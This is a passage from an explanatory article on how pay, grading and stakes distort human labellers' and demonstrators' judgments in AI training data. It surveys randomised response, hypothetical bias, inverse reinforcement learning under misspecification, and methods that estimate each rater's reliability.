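- after any other number, "I did not let a chatbot choose".

Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth*, use the same odds to explain the method. The company sees only "true" or "false", and doesn't know which statement the contributor was responding to. If π is the share who let a chatbot choose and p is the chance of getting the first statement, the share responding "true" is

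λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The company knows p and observes λ, so it can work out

π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

If p is one third and 60 per cent of contributors respond "true", then 20 per cent let a chatbot choose. The company can't tell which ones, because a contributor who responded "true" has an 11 per cent chance of being among them and a contributor who responded "false" has a 33 per cent chance.

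This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 contributors, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The estimate also depends on people following the instructions. If a tenth of them ignore the die and respond at random, the company will estimate that 5 per cent let a chatbot choose even if nobody did.

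For years, researchers often judged these methods by whether more people admitted to something embarrassing, assuming that more admissions meant more honest answers. *Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) cites a large meta-analysis that supported randomised response. But a higher figure can also come from innocent people whose responses count as admissions by mistake. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) found that these false positives undermine a popular variant called the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann) investigated the same problem in the crosswise model and another indirect method.

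A better test is to compare each person's response with what they actually did. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, did this by having people play dice games in which they could cheat, then asking whether they had. A method that produces more admissions isn't necessarily more accurate. A company that tries randomised response should therefore include a question to which everyone's true answer is almost certainly no, and check how many people appear to say yes.

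In principle, contributors could protect their preference comparisons the same way, by reporting their real choice two-thirds of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The developer could correct for the known rate of reversals, but would need about nine times as many labels to measure an evenly divided preference with the same precision. The reversals would also make careless work harder to detect. On gold questions, a careful contributor would appear to be right only 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for someone flipping a coin. Randomised response therefore seems more useful for estimating how common a shortcut is than for collecting the labels themselves.

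### Questions with nothing at stake

A lawyer who rates a chatbot's memo as good enough to send to a client doesn't actually send it. Economists have a similar problem when they value things that nobody buys, such as a clean estuary, by asking people what they would pay. People tend to name larger sums than they pay when the money is real, a gap called hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues found in 2005 that hypothetical values were about 1.35 times as high as values based on real choices.

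Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, argue that these surveys mix two situations. If people think their answers can't affect anything they care about, economic theory can't predict what they will say, because no answer benefits them more than any other. If they think their answers might affect a decision, they have a reason to give whichever answer makes the outcome they want more likely, and whether that answer is truthful depends on the question.

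For example, a town might vote on whether to build a flood barrier and charge every household $30 for it. A resident who thinks the barrier is worth $50 should vote yes, and one who thinks it's worth $20 should vote no. Neither can gain by voting the other way, so both have a reason to be honest. If a charity instead asks whether residents would donate $30, their answers can still affect whether the barrier is built, but they don't have the same reason to be honest. Someone who wants the barrier may say yes to get the fundraising started, then leave the paying to others.

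Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, tested this theory in a field experiment where people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results fitted it. They also argue that researchers may learn little about surveys whose answers have consequences from experiments whose answers have none.

By this reasoning, developers should tell contributors how their answers will be used. Contractors who don't know who the client is and assume that hundreds of other people are also rating may reasonably treat a comparison as a question with nothing at stake.

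### Survey answers checked against real votes

Surveys can still come close to real behaviour if people take the questions seriously. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then accepted or rejected the applicant in a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to test several ways of asking the same question in a survey.

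In 2014, they surveyed 1,979 citizens from those municipalities about invented applicants, who varied in seven characteristics such as age, education and country of origin. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two, described either in a paragraph or in a table. Most could accept or reject each applicant, but one group had to choose between two, as did a separate sample of students and university staff.

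The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chance of rejection and compared the results with the real votes. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Format | Average gap | Largest gap | People who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
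| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two in a table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The format that best matched the real votes showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept or reject each one. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and this format reproduced that penalty almost exactly. The single-paragraph format looked most like the leaflet voters had received, but it showed no clear penalty.

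Hainmueller and colleagues think that people paid more attention when they saw two applicants at a time. Fewer of them accepted everyone, and they spent about 60 per cent longer on the tasks without complaining more about the survey's length. Neither comparison is quite fair, because these people judged 20 applicants instead of 10, so they had more chances to reject someone and spent less time on each applicant. The closer match between their choices and the real votes is stronger evidence that they paid more attention.

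Even the best format predicted the rejection rate poorly. Its results implied that voters would reject 21 per cent of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37 per cent. A survey can therefore show which characteristics matter while giving a false idea of how strict people are. If the same is true of AI data, a developer could learn from comparisons that lawyers prefer memos with fewer citations, but not how many of those memos the lawyers would send.

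Preference comparisons already show two answers side by side, but they usually make raters choose one. The Swiss results suggest also asking whether each answer is acceptable, although nobody tested this on AI raters. The results also suggest matching contributors to the people whose decisions the model should reflect, since the university sample did far worse than local voters in the same format.

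Developers don't always want a close match with real behaviour. Voters in the secret ballots discriminated by country of origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits, and a model trained to reproduce their votes would do the same.

### A month's income for a correct answer

If people take questions more seriously when more depends on them, very high stakes might remove most mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, using problems that people often get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

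In one problem, about breast cancer screening, 1 per cent of women in an age group have cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer, but people usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare cancer is. Each student given this task solved one such problem stated in percentages and another, about a different situation, stated with a diagram and numbers of people. Other tasks included logic puzzles and questions with a tempting wrong answer.

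| Task | Correct with $1.30 at stake | Correct with $130 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Probability problem in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Probability problem in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Abstract card puzzle | 19% | 14% |
| Similar puzzle about checking drinkers' ages | 59% | 62% |

Students spent 39 per cent longer on the questions when offered the larger bonus, but only the improvement in the first row was clearly more than chance. In another task, an arbitrary number influenced students' estimates just as much with the larger bonus as with the smaller one. Experimental economists and students who predicted the results expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25 per cent on average.

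Enke and colleagues suggest that more effort helps people resist a tempting answer, but that solving harder problems requires looking at them the right way. The table supports this. With the small bonus, stating the probability problem in numbers of people more than doubled the share of correct answers, while the hundredfold increase in pay did not.

The students tried harder and still believed the wrong answer, so most of these mistakes don't come from a difference between what people say and what they think. If a doctor approves a chatbot's misleading explanation of a screening result because they believe it, a larger bonus probably won't help, but a diagram or a calculator might.

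### Consequences that reward steering

Giving contributors real influence over the model can make them more careful, but it also gives them more reason to steer it. Suppose five specialists vote on which of two answers a model should give. If four of them are each equally likely to choose either answer, the fifth specialist's vote will decide the result 37.5 per cent of the time. If reading the answers carefully raises this specialist's chance of finding the better one from 50 to 90 per cent, and they value having the model give that answer at $10, careful reading is worth $1.50 to them. With 300 other voters instead of four, it's worth about 18 cents.

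Now suppose the specialist's employer would pay them $10 if the worse answer won. Voting for it would be worth $3.75 on the small panel and about 46 cents in the large group. A smaller group increases the incentive to be careful and the incentive to steer the result by the same proportion.

Carson and Groves's argument doesn't remove this problem, because economists call an answer honest if it states the outcome the person wants. In the vote on the flood barrier, residents' own interests are supposed to count. A solicitor who votes for the answer that sends everyone to a solicitor may also be honest in this sense, but real judgment, by definition, leaves the solicitor's own interests out. A question can therefore encourage this kind of honesty and still produce a distorted label.

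Pooled training also differs from a vote on a single barrier because a reward model generalises from each choice to other prompts. A campaigner may therefore pick the worse of two answers about asylum law to influence the trained model's answers about immigration in general.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by making the consequences fall on the contributor's own work rather than on the model. For example, a solicitor could compare drafts of 50 letters that their firm needs to send, knowing that the firm will pick one letter at random and use the draft the solicitor chose for it. Since any of the 50 could be picked, the solicitor has reason to read the drafts of each letter properly, and choosing a worse draft would only hurt the solicitor. The developer could collect labels from many firms to keep the solicitor's influence on the model small.

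This works only when contributors would use the answer themselves. A solicitor who chooses a letter for their own client is a good judge of letters, but the arrangement gives them no reason to be impartial about whether a tenant with a leaking roof needs a solicitor. For that question, the developer would do better to ask housing advisers who help tenants for free, and to pay them by the hour whichever answer they choose.

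## Learning methods that allow for the contributor's motive

All of these designs try to change what contributors submit. A developer could instead accept the submissions as they are and try to infer the real judgment behind them. This requires a model of how people's aims, including pay and grades, affect what they submit. If the model is right, the developer can infer people's aims from their submissions and train only on the aims it wants.

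### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to demonstrations. It looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. From recordings of drivers, a program might infer that people value arriving soon and keeping their distance from cyclists. It could then apply those values on a street with no demonstrations, which is hard to do by copying.

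People make mistakes, so most methods don't assume that every action is the best one available. As Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, one common assumption is noisy rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here the value of an action is the total reward a person can expect if they take it and act well afterwards, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, a person picks it 50 per cent of the time when β = 0, 73 per cent when β = 1, and 95 per cent when β = 3.

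With two options and β = 1, the noisy-rationality model is the Bradley-Terry formula, so ordinary preference training already relies on a version of it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains where the formula comes from. Each time a contributor compares two answers, random noise changes how good each one seems, and the contributor picks whichever seems better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

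### A check that only the assessor wants

Suppose a trainee pharmacist records herself dispensing prescriptions so that a model can learn to do the same. She has already checked the patient's allergies, and nothing can have changed since. Checking again would waste time, which she values at −0.5 points, while moving on is worth zero. But an assessor who likes to see care will watch the recording, and the extra credit for checking again is worth 2 points to the trainee, which brings its total value to 1.5 points. With β at 1, she checks again 82 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent if nobody were grading her.

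A program that has no information about the assessor will infer that the second check is worth 1.5 points in itself. A model that copied the demonstrator would check again 82 per cent of the time, but a model trained to maximise the inferred reward would do so every time. If the program had assigned the reward to each check, the model would earn the most by checking over and over.

The mistake also carries over to new settings. In a pharmacy where the check takes three times as long, the trainee would lose 1.5 points by repeating it, and without an assessor she would repeat it only 18 per cent of the time. The program would still recommend repeating the check, because it put the benefit at 2 points before subtracting points for the time it takes.

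### Demonstrators who are trying to teach

Some demonstrators add unnecessary steps to help the learner. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of a cook who washes their hands with exaggerated care after touching raw chicken, so that a beginner will notice. They describe a teacher as someone who chooses a demonstration according to how strongly it would lead an observer to the right goal:

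P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | demonstration)^α

The larger α is, the more the teacher favours the clearest demonstration.

An experiment on Mechanical Turk tested this with 60 people, who moved around a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted two points, and participants knew which. Half played only for their own points. The others also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the points that person earned as a bonus.

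People who were teaching wandered across several safe colours and looped back over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just playing. They lost no points on these detours, because safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, built on the assumption that everyone was just playing, inferred the value of each colour more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the players' routes.

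A teacher's detour and a trainee's second check can look alike because neither helps to finish the task. The teacher earned more when the learner understood the real rewards, so the detour made the inference more accurate. But the trainee earns more by impressing the assessor, regardless of what a model learns from the recording.

### Which way to be wrong

A developer who expects demonstrators to teach could design a program that looks for hidden lessons in what they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if that expectation is wrong. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere uses them equally often, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it's fine.

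Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it takes the walk literally, it should raise the chance that grass is forbidden to two-thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it should be certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was only going somewhere.

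Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is the safer one in any task where the person and the robot want the same result. The proof takes two steps:

- A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task, because a teacher, by definition, chooses behaviour that helps that robot at least as much.
- With someone who is just doing the task, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its interpretation is the best response to that person.

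So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching but is watching someone who isn't.

They then tried both kinds of program on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal program was more accurate even on the routes of people who had been asked to teach, although the difference in that group could be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that people vary, since the mathematical model of teaching fitted better than the model of just playing for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. In simulations, that much variation lowered accuracy to 90 per cent for the program built on the assumption that people were teaching, which explains only part of its poor performance.

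A more realistic model of people did not fix the problem, and Milli and Dragan show that it can make inferences about their goals less accurate. In a small constructed example, one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but assigns a lower probability to the true goals behind them (12.5 per cent compared with about 15). It is better at predicting an action that would reveal the goal anyway, but worse at predicting the one action that either goal could produce. A developer therefore can't judge a model of its contributors only by how well it predicts their labels.

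The proof doesn't cover the trainee pharmacist's case, because it assumes that demonstrators depart from simply doing the task only in ways that help the learner, and her second check doesn't help. A program designed to treat demonstrations as teaching would probably make matters worse, because it would interpret the check as a deliberate sign that checking twice is important.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

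Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a program can't learn both what a person wants and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, however much data it has. For example, if another trainee always checks the allergies twice, at least three explanations fit that behaviour perfectly.

| Value of checking again | Value of moving on | How she chooses | What she does |
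|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Checks again |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Checks again |
| 0 | 0 | Always checks, whatever the values | Checks again |

Watching her in more pharmacies doesn't help, because in any setting, someone who always does what they like least behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always does what they like most.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. To get the second explanation from the first, one only has to reverse the values and the way of choosing, which adds almost nothing to its length. The third needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is among the simplest explanations possible. A realistic account of a person, with particular values and particular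 weaknesses, is longer than that. (The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.)

The developer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that no amount of observation can supply. One example is that people don't consistently choose what they like least. Even a weak assumption can rule out a great many explanations. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many such assumptions. But assuming that people generally act on their values isn't enough for the trainees, since a trainee who wants a good grade is acting on her values.

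### Which wrong assumptions matter

Any model of contributors will be wrong in some respects, but some errors do much more damage than others. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors a program can tolerate if it has unlimited data. If it assumes noisy rationality but uses the wrong β, it still correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, it can still find the best way to behave, as long as people take the best action more often than any other in every situation. A program that assumes people never make mistakes has no such tolerance.

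A program that assumes noisy rationality can handle a tired contributor's random answers, but not those of the trainee, who chooses the worse option 82 per cent of the time.

Assuming the wrong discount rate can also lead to the wrong conclusion. The discount rate is how much less people care about a reward for each step they have to wait. Someone who skips a backup may not care about losing the files, or may care but give little weight to next month. Wrong beliefs about what actions lead to can cause the same problem. These failures are not inevitable, and some disappear if the developer can rule out most rewards in advance.

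In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far the inferred reward could be from the true one, instead of asking only whether the two were equivalent. They concluded that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the reward.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

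Practical methods usually attempt something more modest than separating all of a person's motives. They estimate how good each demonstrator is and learn more from the better ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without any record of who is skilled, as long as the data show who gave which demonstration. When there is a fixed set of possible actions, they assume that

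P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ)/number of actions

where ρ is the demonstrator's skill. This is the effort model from the first section with skill in place of effort. The program estimates the best policy and everyone's skill together, looking for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. Skill can also vary with the situation, so that one person counts as an expert at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

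A version of the method was tested on 300 demonstrations in which six people used a robot arm to put a square nut on a peg. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, the trained robot succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best method that treated all operators alike. With all 300 demonstrations, the two methods tied at 78 per cent. In a separate test on chess endgames, the program correctly ranked five groups of players by skill without being given their ratings.

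However, the formula treats every mistake as random. If most trainees add a needless second check, the program will treat the check as part of the best policy and rate the experienced pharmacist who skips it as less skilled. The same error occurred with the checklists that gave experienced physicians lower marks than students.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that mistakes are random. They model each demonstrator's actions as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions, and the bad behaviour can follow its own pattern. A program is trained to predict which demonstrator each action came from. Because the proportions differ between demonstrators, these predictions can be used to sort the actions into two kinds.

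But the program can't tell which kind is good, which is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking an expert to check five actions, though they find that one is usually enough. They then let the simulated robot practise and keep refining the program's scores.

The experiment used six artificial demonstrators that controlled simulated bodies. On a two-legged walking task where half the data was good, the new method scored 3,959 points. Beliaev and colleagues' method scored 440, and a standard method that received only the good half scored 3,703. When only a tenth of the data was good, 57 per cent of the actions the new method labelled good in its first round of sorting on the same task were bad. After practice, that fell to 8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Beliaev and colleagues' method doesn't let the robot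 practise. All six demonstrators also shared exactly the same good and bad behaviour, whereas people's behaviour would differ.

In principle, this approach could isolate a habit that trainees adopt for an assessor, if some trainees cared more about the grade than others. The result would then depend heavily on who checked the five actions. If the developer asked the assessor who rewards second checks, the program would label those checks as good.

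### Models of individual raters

Preference comparisons allow a similar correction. The usual one, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, gives each rater their own β. The program then models a rater with a low β as less consistent and gives their choices less influence. One number per person is a crude summary, and newer versions let it vary with the type of question or with characteristics of the rater. But a positive β can only make a preference look weaker or stronger, so it can't represent someone who picks the longer answer when they think the shorter one is better.

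*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater in more detail, using nine estimated probabilities, such as the chance that the rater calls a pair a tie when the first answer is really better. The method starts with a guess about which answer is better in each pair, uses it to estimate how reliable each rater is, uses those reliabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then drops apparent ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

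The experiments tested this correction on two small language models, with three training methods and two public datasets, one of which had 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the correction improved the trained model in 10 of 12 cases. Most of the gains were between one and three percentage points, but the largest was 20 points, in a case where ordinary training had made the model far worse.

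The correction can detect a rater who avoids committing to an answer or favours whichever comes first, but not one who favours length, because the nine probabilities don't depend on what the answers are like. It also has no outside standard, so a reliable rater is essentially one who agrees with other reliable raters. Like peer prediction, it can therefore favour people who share a shortcut over people who read carefully. Some raters with very low scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a company that used the scores to dismiss people would make mistakes.

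All of these methods require a record of who supplied each piece of data. Huang and colleagues point out that many public preference datasets don't include one. For their second dataset, they had to treat everyone whose rating came first in the list as one person, everyone whose rating came second as another, and so on.

### The same person under two incentives

Knowing who supplied a label helps a developer tell contributors apart, but to separate one person's motives, the developer has to see what happens when a motive changes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose behaviour depends on the sum of two rewards: a private one that stays the same in every task, and one that belongs to the task and that the program knows. They show that a single task can't reveal the private reward, but that a program able to choose the tasks can find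 it quickly.

The method estimates how much a person values an action by changing the reward for it. Suppose a second check is worth between −1 and 1 points to the trainee. The program first records whether she checks again when doing so earns nothing. If she does, the program next deducts half a point for checking again, and if she doesn't, it offers her half a point. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices are enough to find the value to within 0.01 points. This assumes that she never makes a mistake and that the program knows exactly how much she values each gain or loss of points.

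When the trainee's choices are noisy, the developer can instead use how often she makes each choice. Suppose the assessor's credit is worth 1 point to her in some randomly chosen sessions and 2 points in others, and she checks again 62 per cent of the time in the first kind of session and 82 per cent in the second. Under the noisy-rational formula, checking again leads not checking by 0.5 points in the first kind and 1.5 in the second, so each point of credit adds one point to the lead. With no credit, the lead would be −0.5 points, and she would check again 38 per cent of the time. The developer can thus estimate what she would do without a grade, even though it has never seen her work ungraded. It doesn't need to know her β, which changes the size of the lead but not its sign.

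This also supplies the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. If the developer assumes that people like credit, then a trainee who checks more often when checking earns more credit isn't always choosing the worst option.

Extrapolating takes a lot of data, though. With 400 choices at each level of credit, the estimate of −0.5 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.5, barely small enough to show that she doesn't value the check. If she believed that nobody was grading her, 400 ungraded choices would give a margin of 0.2. The extrapolation also assumes that each point of credit has the same effect, which is wrong if she cares only whether anyone is watching.

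A developer that only wants to correct an average across contributors can randomly assign different people to each condition. To correct one person's labels, it has to observe that person in both conditions, because the same incentive affects people differently. For example, a $5 bonus means less to a surgeon than to a student.

A developer could apply the same idea to a reward model by recording the conditions under which each label was made: the pay scheme, the time limit, the version of the reviewer's guide, and whether the contributor expected a review. The model would learn a score for the answer and, separately, how much each condition changes contributors' choices. The developer would use only the answer's score to train the main model. The conditions have to vary independently of the work. If only the hard cases carried a bonus, for example, the model couldn't separate the effect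 of the bonus from the effect of the difficulty. Nobody appears to have tested this on the paid contributors who train language models.

Varying the task without varying the assessor could even be misleading. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) divides a reward into a part for the particular task and a part for sensible behaviour in general. It found that learning from one task could train a successful agent without recovering a useful reward, and that learning from several tasks at once solved this. But if the same assessor graded every task, a liking for second checks would affect all the grades, and the program would learn it as part of the reward for sensible behaviour.

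Some labels have no real judgment behind them to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people sometimes answer without having any preference. If a contributor never read the second answer, a record of their pay may help explain why, but it can't show which answer they would have chosen.
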